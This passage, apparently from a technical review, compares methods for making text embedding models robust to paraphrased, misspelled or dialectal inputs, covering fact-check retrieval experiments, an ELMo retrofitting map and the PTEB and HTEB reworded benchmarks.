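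Changing sentence structure helped most. When all eight rewordings were of the same kind, Mistral-7B's score rose from 72.9 to 78.1 with changed structure, 77.0 with ordinary paraphrases and 74.3 with sentences implied by the original. (The starting score is lower than in the table because it comes from a different layer.) Yu and colleagues wrote that structural rewording brought negligible improvements when they trained QZhou-Embedding. It may help more here because sentence structure skews an untrained model's embeddings more.

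The rewordings also lose information. With eight of them, the score for recognising the emotion in a text fell from 50.7 to 47.5. The score for spotting product reviews that describe something that didn't happen, a task close to a test of selectivity, fell from 74.9 to 71.6. The average over ten tasks beyond STS rose from 62.9 to 63.7, but almost entirely because the score for recognising duplicate questions rose from 69.2 to 77.6.

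Thirukovalluru and Dhingra skipped search tasks because rewording millions of documents would cost too much. Rewording only the queries would cost less, but one of their experiments suggests that it could hurt performance. When they used all 32 rewordings on one sentence of each STS pair, the score fell from 72.9 without rewordings to 68.9 or 69.9, depending on which sentence they chose. They suspect that averaging concentrates a vector on the core of the sentence, while the other sentence's vector still contains minor details.

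This result may not carry over to search. An STS score compares similarities across many unrelated pairs, whereas a search ranks documents for one query, so a drop in similarity that affects all documents equally leaves their order unchanged. In Cheng and colleagues' photo search, averaging only on the query side helped slightly.

The experiments also don't show whether GenEOL makes embeddings more invariant. Suppose two people word a query differently and the language model writes the same eight rewordings for both. The two averages then differ in only one of their nine terms, so they are a ninth as far apart as the original embeddings. For queries with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance falls from 0.316 to 0.035. But the model's rewordings may preserve the difference between the two queries. If every rewording preserved it fully, the averages would be as far apart as the original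 embeddings.

To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to reword the test texts before GenEOL processes them, for example with the fresh paraphrases of *PTEB*. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra varied only the prompt around the text. When they made small changes to the prompt's spacing, Mistral-7B's average score had a standard deviation of 1.44 without rewordings and 0.01 with them. Across three differently worded prompts, the deviation fell with rewordings from 3.24 to 0.88 for Llama-3-8B but rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 0.76 to 0.88.

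### An orthogonal map inside ELMo

Rotating the vectors that enter the network might make search less fragile, though rotating all the final embeddings together can't. *Retrofitting Contextualized Word Embeddings with Paraphrases* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used input rotation to correct ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the sentence around it. The paper compared ELMo's original vectors for words that appear in both sentences of a pair in MRPC, a collection of paraphrased news sentences. For 28.3% of these words, the two vectors were further apart than those of "good" and "bad" are on average in random sentences.

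Shi and colleagues multiply every input word vector $\mathbf w$ by a matrix $M$ and train only this matrix. Let $d(M\mathbf w;S_1,S_2)$ be the distance between the vectors that ELMo then gives the word in sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$. The loss is

$$\sum\max\bigl(0,\ d(M\mathbf w;S_1,S_2)+\gamma-d(M\mathbf w;\hat S_1,\hat S_2)\bigr)+\lambda\,\|I-M^{\mathsf T}M\|$$

The sum runs over all paraphrase pairs and all words the two sentences share. $\hat S_1$ and $\hat S_2$ are a mismatched pair, in which a random sentence containing the same word replaces one of the paraphrases. If a word's vectors lie 3.35 apart in the paraphrases and 3.97 apart in the mismatched pair, a margin $\gamma$ of 3 gives a loss of 2.38. The last term keeps $M$ close to orthogonal, so that the input vectors for different words stay distinct.

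The training data came from three collections: 2,753 paraphrase pairs from MRPC, 20,000 from Quora and 5,000 from PAN. Shi and colleagues then measured the average distance between a shared word's two vectors in the test pairs of each collection:

| Test pairs | Paraphrases, before → after | Non-paraphrases, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3.35 → 1.80 | 3.97 → 4.73 |
| Quora | 3.17 → 1.34 | 4.42 → 5.49 |
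| PAN | 4.03 → 1.21 | 6.26 → 6.54 |

The map moved words in paraphrases closer together and words in other pairs farther apart, so it did more than shrink all the distances. But the loss compares only words that occur in both sentences, so it never compares "kid" with "child". Also, the negatives are random sentences, which rarely differ from the original by just a negation or a reversed direction.

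The corrected model did better on most tasks, including several that have little to do with paraphrasing:

| Task | ELMo | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), accuracy | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SICK-E), accuracy | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| STS 2015, correlation | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| STS-B, correlation | 0.65 | 0.67 |

These results are for a map trained on all three collections. Shi and colleagues write that it gave the best improvement on every task, but in their results it was best or tied for best on only four of nine. They copied the scores for uncorrected ELMo from another paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gains.

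They also tested question answering on passages with an added misleading sentence. When that sentence resembled the question, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 36.1% to 40.8%. This shows a kind of robustness, but neither the questions nor the passages were reworded.

Shi and colleagues left newer models such as BERT to future work, and no one seems to have published a repeat on a modern encoder. The method should be easy to try, since it needs only a few thousand pairs and one matrix. But it changes every text's vector, so an operator would have to embed the whole collection again.

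### Adjusting the finished vectors

The simplest corrections to finished vectors target how the embeddings spread out in space. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that the vectors of current models all contain nearly the same component, their mean $\boldsymbol\mu$. An operator can subtract it or project each vector off its direction:

$$\mathbf e-\boldsymbol\mu\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbf e-\frac{\mathbf e\cdot\boldsymbol\mu}{\|\boldsymbol\mu\|^2}\,\boldsymbol\mu$$

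Ren and colleagues prefer the projection because it cancels part of the error from estimating the mean. They tested it on 38 models with MMTEB, a multilingual version of MTEB. Classification improved significantly for 29 models and worsened significantly for none.

Older methods go further by removing or weakening the directions along which the vectors vary most. *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018) only weakens them. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Full whitening hurt all five models on which Ren and colleagues tested it.

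Whitening can magnify the small shifts that rewording causes in an embedding. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. Whitening divides by these standard deviations, so a rewording that moved a text's embedding by 0.01 along each direction now moves it by 0.1 along the first and 1 along the second.

None of these methods uses paraphrases to choose which directions to remove, so there is no particular reason to expect them to remove the effect of rewording. Ahtesham and Zhong's measurements in language models suggest that, for the same reduction in the effect of rewording, removing the directions of greatest variation loses slightly more meaning than removing random directions.

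Cosine similarity alone is a poor guide to whether such a correction works, because removing a component that all embeddings share can make paraphrases look less alike without changing any ranking. A correction can also make paraphrases look more alike just by adding a shared component. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal vectors of an English sentence and its paraphrase in DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, before and after removing information about the sentence's Spanish translation. In the early layers, projecting out the translation's direction hardly changed the similarity, because the sentence had almost no component along it. Subtracting the translation's whole vector from both texts made them much more similar, but only because both then contained the subtracted vector.

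*OpenStamp* (2026), a method for adding hidden watermarks to text written by language models, uses a learned matrix to convert a model's internal vectors so that their similarities match those of good sentence embeddings. The matrix was trained on 1.5 million pairs of vectors but no paraphrases. It increased the cosine similarity between 500 texts and their paraphrases, but the comparison includes only paraphrase pairs, so it doesn't show whether unrelated texts also became more similar.

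Changing the similarity threshold for a match doesn't solve the problem either, because any threshold low enough to accept a paraphrase that scores 0.95 will also accept a flight in the reverse direction that scores 0.97.

### Moving texts towards images

Another correction targets the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings in CLIP-style models. Chowers and colleagues take the vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, remove the part that lies along the main directions in which texts differ, and move all text embeddings by what remains. Rewording doesn't meet the assumptions of their robustness proof, and almost none of the movement it causes is in the direction of the gap.

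Chowers and colleagues tested the method on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The model embeds the question together with each possible answer and picks the text closest to the image. To reword the answers, they replaced the correct one with another that the dataset accepts and drew three new wrong answers at random from the whole dataset. Accuracy on the reworded answers rose as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original answers stayed the same. They plot the increase but don't report the numbers.

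The algebra makes this increase hard to interpret. For an image $\mathbf y$ and a text $\mathbf x$, both of length 1, moving the text by $\mathbf v$ gives a squared distance of

$$\|\mathbf y-(\mathbf x+\mathbf v)\|^2=\bigl(2+\|\mathbf v\|^2-2\,\mathbf y\cdot\mathbf v\bigr)-2\,\mathbf y\cdot\mathbf x+2\,\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf x$$

The part in brackets is the same for every text, so the correction can change the order of two texts only if $\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf x$ differs between them. This term doesn't depend on the image, so if accuracy on the reworded answers rose, the correction must have favoured the correct answers because of a difference between the texts.

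The random wrong answers could have created such a difference. An answer drawn from another question may make no sense, such as "Tuesday" for the colour of a bus, and a sensible answer may differ from a nonsensical one along $\mathbf v$. The increase would then come from spotting answers that don't fit the question rather than from handling paraphrases better. A cleaner test would keep the original wrong answers and reword only the correct one.

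Changing the template around a class name would also be a purer test of rewording. Chowers and colleagues note that this can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%, for example when "a photo of a" becomes "an image of". They compared over 400 templates on ImageNet and found that the resulting shifts in the class-name embeddings were extremely correlated. If a new template moved every class name by exactly the same vector, each image would keep its nearest class, so the lost accuracy must come from differences between the shifts.

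### Switching off a feature in a medical model

Researchers outside embedding research have tested a correction inside the network more thoroughly. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It counts a flip when at least one paraphrase of a yes-or-no question changes the answer.

To find a cause, they collected 158 flips by Google's MedGemma-4B and analysed its internal vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each vector into a few of 16,384 features. One feature's activation often changed greatly between a question and its paraphrase. It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but 23 for "Big heart?". The feature responded to formal tone rather than particular words, and the model answered more cautiously when it was active.

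Their correction subtracts the feature's contribution from the internal vector $\mathbf x$ for every question:

$$\mathbf x-a\,\mathbf r$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf r$ is its direction. This operation resembles the projection used on finished embeddings, but the researchers chose the direction by comparing questions with their paraphrases.

They also tried input normalisation with a fixed template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The system looks for one of 14 medical findings or a common synonym in the question and inserts it into the template. Claim normalisation applies the same idea to fact-checking. The table shows the results on X-rays from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC) and one in Valencia (PadChest):

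| | Flips, MIMIC | Accuracy, MIMIC | Flips, PadChest | Accuracy, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Feature off | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

Switching off another feature with a similar average activation left the flip rate on MIMIC at 15.4%, so the effect is specific to the first feature. The model also didn't become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray. When Sadanandan and Behzadan showed it another patient's image, it changed its answer 32.4% of the time, up from 30.8% before the correction.

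Using the template prevents fewer flips than switching off the feature, but it reduces accuracy less. On MIMIC, the template prevents 5.3 points of flips for each point of accuracy lost, and switching off the feature prevents 3.7.

The template should have prevented more flips. The model always gives the same answer to the same question and image, so paraphrases converted to the same template can't cause a flip. The remaining 12.4% must come from wordings that the system failed to recognise or assigned to different findings. The 12% of questions without a known finding pass through unchanged. A better list of synonyms might therefore reduce flips further without changing the model.

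An embedding model would respond to a template in the same way, since identical inputs get identical vectors. But a template could also merge questions that should stay different. If the system rewrote both "Is cardiomegaly present?" and "Has the cardiomegaly improved?" as the first question, the encoder could no longer separate them. Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't test such pairs.

Some of the flips may not have been errors. The tests of the corrections used 4,407 MIMIC questions, but the final benchmark has only 3,266 because a language model had filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. These numbers suggest that the larger set was unfiltered, in which case some of its paraphrases should have received a different answer. The filter rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation, and switching off the feature had its largest effect on questions similar to these, where flips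 fell from 28.4% to 17.6%.

### Tests on new rewordings

A correction may work only for the kinds of rewording that its developers used to build it. The table compares what each correction was based on with the texts that tested it:

| Correction | Basis | Rewordings in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Query expansion, Cheng and colleagues | No fitting | COCO captions reworded by GPT-3 |
| GenEOL | Prompts, one of them tuned on STS-B | None |
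| Map inside ELMo, Shi and colleagues | Paraphrases from three collections | Other pairs from the same collections |
| Mean removal, Ren and colleagues | Average embedding | None, only ordinary MMTEB texts |
| *OpenStamp* | Sentence embeddings | 500 paraphrased texts |
| Moving texts, Chowers and colleagues | Average image and text | Other accepted answers |
| Feature off, Sadanandan and Behzadan | 158 flips on MIMIC | MIMIC and PadChest |
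| Template, Sadanandan and Behzadan | List of findings | MIMIC and PadChest |

Switching off the feature reduced flips by 20% on PadChest, compared with 31% on MIMIC. The PadChest result is the strongest test of transfer because the feature came from flips on a different hospital's images. But GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for both datasets, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new X-rays and questions than to new styles of rewording.

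Query expansion is the only correction to embedding models with results for both rank overlap and search accuracy on rewordings it wasn't fitted to. Its gains were small, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether queries with different meanings still returned different photos.

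## Training and input rewriting compared on fact-check retrieval

The experiments described so far tested training methods and corrections on different models and data, so their gains are hard to compare. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) applied both to the same encoder and tested them on the same texts.

The comparison used claim matching, which uses embedding search to find an existing fact-check for a post so that nobody has to write a new one. False claims keep returning after fact-checkers have debunked them, often in slightly different words. A post and its fact-check don't have to mean the same thing. For example, if a post claims that COVID-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu, the right result is a fact-check about the higher death rate of COVID-19.

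The study used three English collections:

| Collection | Test claims | Fact-checks to search |
|---|---|---|
| CheckThat22 | 202 tweets | 14,231 short verified claims |
| FactCheckTweet | 537 tweets | 59,951 full articles |
| Meedan | 721 claims, mostly from WhatsApp tiplines | 1,261 texts of about 80 words |

The score is MAP@20, the mean average precision over the first 20 results. If each claim has one matching fact-check, this is the same measure as the MRR in the CAPOT experiments, except that the cutoff is 20 results instead of 10. A system that always ranked the right fact-check second would then score 0.5.

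### Six kinds of edit

Magomere and colleagues edited the tweets in six ways that fact-checkers encounter. Dialect came in four varieties (African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Jamaican Patois and Singlish), and each other edit came in a mild and a strong version:

| Edit | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | Standard capitals | All capitals |
| Typos and slang | Fewest changes | Most changes ("onli as dedli as the siznl flu") |
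| Negation | "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" | The mild version with "It is not true that" in front |
| Replaced names | One name | All names |
| Language-model rewrite | Fewest changes | Most changes |

A software library changed the casing, and GPT-4o made the other edits. For each claim and its fact-check, GPT-4o wrote candidate versions of the claim. In a separate step, it checked each version and accepted it only if the fact-check still applied, the main claim was the same, and the text sounded like something a social-media user would write.

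Three of the researchers checked 60 edited claims by hand, 30 that the verifier had accepted and 30 that it had rejected. They judged all the accepted claims valid, but their figures imply that 24 of the rejected claims were valid too. The verifier rejected strong edits more often than mild ones, so the tests may over-represent edits that are easy to recognise. The manual check covered typos, replaced names and dialects, but not negations or language-model rewrites.

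Some of the edits change a claim's meaning, such as replacing "seasonal flu" with "common cold" or a Harvard study with an Oxford study. A single negation reverses the claim, yet the verifier accepted one for 181 of the 202 CheckThat22 tweets. Magomere and colleagues treat negation as an edit to ignore because the same fact-check settles both a claim and its opposite. By this standard, sentence-t5-large did badly, losing 27.2 points (hundredths of MAP@20) on singly negated claims. The researchers suspect that it was trained with contradictions as hard negatives. Its sensitivity to negation would be an advantage in software where a negation should change the result.

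### Three remedies for one encoder

For the remedies, Magomere and colleagues chose all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet for short), a small and very popular encoder with 110 million parameters.

The first remedy was ordinary fine-tuning with a contrastive loss on 1,195 CheckThat22 tweets and their fact-checks. Each tweet also had a hard negative, the wrong fact-check that a word-matching search ranked highest. The training data included none of the edited claims.

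Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the embeddings of another, the teacher. Here both started as MPNet, and the teacher's weights stayed frozen. For two versions $x$ and $x'$ of the same claim, with $f$ the student and $f_0$ the teacher, the loss is

$$L=\operatorname{mean}\left(\|f_0(x)-f(x)\|^2+\|f_0(x)-f(x')\|^2\right)$$

As in CAPOT, one loss term keeps a text's embedding near its old position and the other pulls the embedding of a reworded version towards it. GPT-4o edited the training tweets to produce 11,593 pairs of an original and an edited claim. Magomere and colleagues then paired different edits of the same claim, such as one with typos and one in Jamaican Patois, which brought the total to 70,954 pairs.

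In about five out of six pairs, $x$ is therefore itself an edited claim, so its old embedding may be a poor target. If the same $x'$ occurs in several pairs, the loss is lowest when its new embedding is the average of its targets. Distillation thus resembles averaging over paraphrases, but the averaging happens during training, so it adds no computation to a search. The training edits also included negations. If some were single negations, the loss trained the encoder to give a claim and its opposite the same embedding.

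The third remedy, claim normalisation, is a form of input normalisation that reduces a rambling post to the one claim a fact-checker would check. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023) introduced it in *From Chaos to Clarity*. They collected 6,388 posts with short versions by professional fact-checkers. The posts average 45 words and the short versions 16. Shortening can change what a post claims. For example, one post mentions that researchers have linked aluminium in the body to osteoporosis and Alzheimer's disease. The fact-checkers' version, "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease", drops osteoporosis and turns the link into a cause. Sundriyal and colleagues scored language models by how closely their output resembled the fact-checkers' wording, so their experiments don't show whether normalisation improves search.

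Later researchers have used it in other settings. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), for example, applies claim normalisation to checking citations.

Magomere and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each incoming claim in formal, standard English, preserving its meaning, before MPNet embedded it. The prompt included three examples: a claim in Singlish, one full of typos and one with a double negation. The rewrite in the typo example also expands "Harris" to "Kamala Harris", which could help retrieve fact-checks that contain her full name.

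### Scores and gaps on edited tweets

Each cell in the table gives MAP@20 on the original CheckThat22 tweets, then on the edited ones. For the normalisation scores, GPT-4o rewrote both sets of tweets. The robustness gaps match those that Magomere and colleagues report elsewhere for double negation and for replacing all names, so the edits appear to be the strong versions.

| Model | Typos | Nigerian Pidgin | All names replaced | Double negation |
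|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Distilled | 0.83 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Normalised input | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned, normalised input | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.94 |

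For typos, fine-tuning raised the score on edited tweets by 9 points and the score on the originals by 14, so the gap between them widened from 8 points to 13. Normalisation closed the gap and scored almost the same as fine-tuning on the edited tweets, but it hardly improved the score on the originals. Fine-tuning therefore works much better than normalisation for people who type carefully and about as well for people who make typos.

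Fine-tuning matched or beat distillation in every column, even though only distillation had trained on edited claims. Distillation looks best on Pidgin, where it cut the gap between the original and Pidgin versions from 9 points to 1, but fine-tuning reached the same 0.80 on the Pidgin versions and scored 7 points higher on the originals. Learning to match tweets to fact-checks seems to have helped more than learning to match two versions of the same tweet.

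Distillation also raised the scores on the original tweets by 6 or 7 points, which is surprising for a loss designed to keep texts near their old embeddings. Perhaps this is because the originals are already messy. A typical one reads "The US drone attack on #Soleimani caught on camera. #IranUsa", and an encoder that has learned to discount slang and typos may also discount hashtags. But the gap for typos grew from 8 points to 10.

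Fine-tuning and normalisation complement each other. Together they scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on all four kinds of edited tweet, compared with between 0.65 and 0.74 without a remedy. Adding distillation as well changed little.

Differences of a few points aren't reliable, because each column contains only 110 to 192 tweets. For example, with normalised input, the fine-tuned model's score on the original tweets dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 in the negation column but hardly changed in the others, although the columns share many tweets.

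The comparison also favours normalisation and distillation, because GPT-4o wrote the edits for both the test and distillation and also did the normalising. The normalisation prompt contained examples of three of the four edits. GPT-4o may also be better at standardising Pidgin it wrote itself than Pidgin written by a Nigerian user.

None of the tests checks whether the encoder can separate near-identical claims that need different fact-checks, such as one about a Harvard study and one about an unrelated Oxford study. The higher scores rule out a collapse, since the encoder still has to pick the right fact-check out of 14,231, but it could have lost finer distinctions without the tests showing it.

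### Claims from other sources

The Meedan claims are a better test of whether the gains carry over. They cover other topics and a different period, and average 150 words, compared with 42 in CheckThat22. Magomere and colleagues added no edits to them, so the results show how well each model handles new claims but not its robustness gap:

| Model | MAP@20 |
|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.525 |
| Distilled | 0.539 |
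| Normalised input | 0.580 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.598 |
| Fine-tuned, normalised input | 0.621 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.640 |
| NV-Embed-v2, normalised input | 0.646 |

Distillation gained only 1.4 points here, so most of its benefit on CheckThat22 seems specific to tweets like those in its training data. Normalisation gained 5.5 points, more than on the original tweets, perhaps because long messages contain more text to clean up. Fine-tuning on tweets also transferred well.

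The best combination gained 9.6 points. The average gain over the seven versions of MPNet that Magomere and colleagues tested is 6.6 points, although at one point they give the average for their remedies as 10.

Fine-tuning and normalisation together make up about five-sixths of the difference between MPNet and NV-Embed-v2, which has about 60 times as many parameters. NV-Embed-v2 was built from a large language model, and Magomere and colleagues suggest that its size and more varied training text make it robust. But they found no significant correlation between the length of the embeddings and the robustness gap across all the models they tested. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also compares encoders built from large language models with smaller ones, and finds that they differ much more on misspellings than on some other edits.

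### Reranking

A system can also correct the results after the embedding search. In Magomere and colleagues' version, the search selects 50 candidate fact-checks, then a reranker reorders them. The reranker is a slower model that reads the claim and a fact-check together. It can't recover a fact-check that the search left out of the 50.

Adding the published gains from reranking to the earlier scores gives approximate results for the edited CheckThat22 tweets:

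| Edit | MPNet | MPNet, reranked | Fine-tuned, normalised input | Fine-tuned, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Double negation | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| All names replaced | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Reranking the unchanged encoder's results therefore works about as well on edited tweets as fine-tuning and normalisation combined. Magomere and colleagues conclude that a strong reranker can't fully compensate for a weak search, which is true of the gap between original and edited tweets. Reranking also improves the results for the original tweets, which still score 4.7 points higher than those with typos and 6.3 points higher than those in Pidgin. For double negation, the gap grows from 4.2 points to 7.5, possibly because the reranker is itself sensitive to negation.

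*Out of Style* (2025) found a similar benefit in systems that retrieve passages to answer questions. A reranker improved retrieval by 16.6% on average for rewritten queries and by 7.4% for the originals.

Reranking can also worsen good results. On CheckThat22, it lowered NV-Embed-v2's scores for every kind of edit, including a drop of 8.2 points for single negation. On FactCheckTweet, it raised the model's scores for every kind of edit, probably because the reranker could process whole articles while the embedding search compared a claim with one paragraph at a time.

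Magomere and colleagues assume that a better search will also improve results after reranking. The last column of the table supports this for fine-tuning, but they didn't combine the reranker with distillation or normalisation.

### Costs

Fine-tuning needs claims that people have matched to fact-checks, which are expensive to collect. Distillation uses synthetic edits instead. After either kind of training, the operator generally has to embed all the fact-checks again. The distillation loss might keep the new embeddings close enough to the old ones for the stored embeddings to remain usable, but nobody has tested this for fact-check retrieval.

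Normalisation requires no training and leaves the stored embeddings valid, but a large language model has to rewrite every incoming claim, which adds delay. A smaller model trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites could reduce the delay. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims with sensitive political or religious content. Fact-checkers see many such claims, so a working system would need to use the original text when the model refuses.

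Reranking runs a second model on 50 candidates for every claim. Switching to NV-Embed-v2 avoids the extra steps, but its embeddings have 4,096 numbers instead of 768, so they need more than five times the storage, and they are slower to compute. Magomere and colleagues give no timings, so the study doesn't show which option takes the least computing time.

The capitalization edit lowered the score of the encoder all-distilroberta-v1 by 35.4 points on CheckThat22, but it did not lower the score of MPNet, which ignores case. Converting every text to lower case would be an easy fix because it would make the two versions of a claim identical.

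### Ordinary rewording

Language-model rewrites come closest to ordinary paraphrases, and their effect depended on the collection. The table shows how much the score changed when a rewrite replaced the original tweet, with mild rewrites first and strong ones second:

| Model | CheckThat22 | FactCheckTweet |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | +1.0, +1.8 | −6.1, −9.2 |
| MPNet, fine-tuned | −1.3, −1.7 | +2.7, +1.6 |
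| sentence-t5-large | +1.8, +1.7 | −3.7, −6.1 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | +3.5, +5.3 | +4.3, +1.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.1, −0.2 | −2.1, −2.6 |

Magomere and colleagues explain the gains by comparing the rewrites to query expansion. On FactCheckTweet, however, strong rewrites lowered MPNet's score by more than 9 points, about as much as replacing all the names did on CheckThat22. Fine-tuning on CheckThat22 removed this loss, but for FactCheckTweet the study reports only the differences between scores on originals and rewrites, so the fine-tuned model may have improved on the rewrites or got worse on the originals.

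Magomere and colleagues didn't test distillation or normalisation on these rewrites, so their study doesn't show whether either remedy helps with ordinary paraphrases. They also didn't test normalisation on FactCheckTweet. Normalisation is itself a language-model rewrite, so it could lower accuracy on claims that didn't need rewriting if it moves MPNet's embeddings as the other rewrites did.

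## Released models compared on reworded test sets

Most developers download a trained encoder instead of training their own, and often choose it by its score on a benchmark such as MTEB. Researchers can measure how much that score depends on the test's exact wording by rewording the test data and rerunning the tests on released models. This requires no training, so one study can cover many current models and tasks.

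Released models differ in many ways at once, so their scores can't be used to determine why one handles rewording better than another. The reworded texts also keep the original correct answers, so if a rewording changes the meaning, an encoder whose output reflects the change loses points.

Frank and Afli have built two benchmarks of this kind for text embeddings, PTEB and HTEB.

### How PTEB rewords its tests

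*PTEB* appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026. Any fixed set of paraphrases could end up in the training data of later models, so PTEB uses a language model to write new ones for every evaluation.

The researchers first needed a language model that could check whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning. They had three open models rate sentence pairs from nine STS datasets and compared the results with human ratings. Gemma-3-27B's ratings were closest to the human ones, with an average Spearman correlation of 83.2, higher than three of the five embedding models they later tested. All three language models were less reliable on long texts. Their average correlation was above 80 for texts of fewer than ten words and 64.5 for texts of twenty words or more.

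Gemma then rated paraphrases that it and the other two models had written:

| Paraphraser | Similarity to the original (0 to 5) | Edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.39 | 0.63 | 5.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 | 1.24 |

The edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The researchers chose Gemma because it was the fastest and changed the most words, although its paraphrases had the lowest similarity rating. Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, so they also had three other models rate them, and the average ratings ranged from 4.22 to 4.68. They then tested each encoder on six sets of paraphrases and averaged the scores.

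### Drops by task, language and model size

*PTEB* covers five encoders in English and four on multilingual datasets. The full paper counts 25 languages, although the abstract of the conference version mentions only 10. The table shows how many points the average score changed after rewording:

| Task | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Semantic textual similarity | −3.9 | −2.7 |
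| Scoring summaries | −3.6 | – |
| Clustering | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Retrieval | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Reranking | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Deciding whether two texts match | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | −2.7 | −1.2 |

The researchers suspect that classification scores fell most because classification relies on keywords, which paraphrasing replaces. In English, scores for retrieval and reranking, the tasks closest to search, fell by little more than a point, but each figure comes from a single dataset. The retrieval dataset is ArguAna, in which the query is a whole argument and the encoder must find a counterargument. Rewording seems to affect long texts less. The average score rose by half a point on STS22, whose texts average 461 words, but fell by 10.5 points on STS12, whose texts average 11. Scores for short search queries may therefore fall more than the ArguAna result suggests. In the CAPOT experiments, the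 baseline's recall on Natural Questions was almost eight points lower for paraphrased questions.

The individual models show again why the robustness gap is misleading on its own. These are English averages over the seven tasks:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 69.6 | 66.0 | 3.6 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 3.7 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 63.0 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
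| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 3.0 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 49.4 | 49.2 | 0.1 |

EmbeddingGemma has almost no gap and by far the lowest scores. The five models rank in the same order in both columns, so the model with the best original score is also the best on reworded texts.

Larger models didn't lose fewer points on reworded texts. On the similarity datasets, the Qwen3 embedding model lost 4.2 points with 0.6 billion parameters, 5.5 with 4 billion and 5.0 with 8 billion. The largest version still scored highest on the reworded texts, at 79.9 compared with 77.2 for the smallest.

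### Eight kinds of change in HTEB

HTEB, from May 2026, covers 16 open models, 32 datasets and 42 languages. Gemma again rewrites the texts, this time in eight ways:

- **Wording and style:** it paraphrases the text, translates it into another language and back, or switches between formal and informal style.
- **Length:** it expands the text, summarises it, or expands it and then summarises the result.
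- **Language:** it translates all texts into one language, or each text into a language picked at random.

For retrieval and reranking, only the queries change. Eleven of the models ran on the 19 English datasets, and the table shows seven of them:

| Model | Original | Wording and style | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 61.8 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 73.0 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
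| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.8 | 68.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small | 71.5 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 67.1 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 36.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 37.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 63.2 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 69.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 53.6 |

The score falls by 8.4 points on average across the three groups. Nearly two-thirds of that drop comes from translation, where English-only models such as all-MiniLM lose almost 30 points. Frank and Afli point out that this loss isn't a lack of robustness if the users all write English. Without the translation tests, the average drop is 4.56 points.

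Translation also accounts for the most visible change at the top of the ranking. NV-Embed-v2 falls from first place to fourth in the overall HTEB score but stays first for changes in wording and style and for changes in length. An operator with only English texts would have no reason to replace it. Its score on reworded or restyled texts is also higher than all-mpnet's score on the originals, so choosing a stronger model can more than make up for the loss from rewording.

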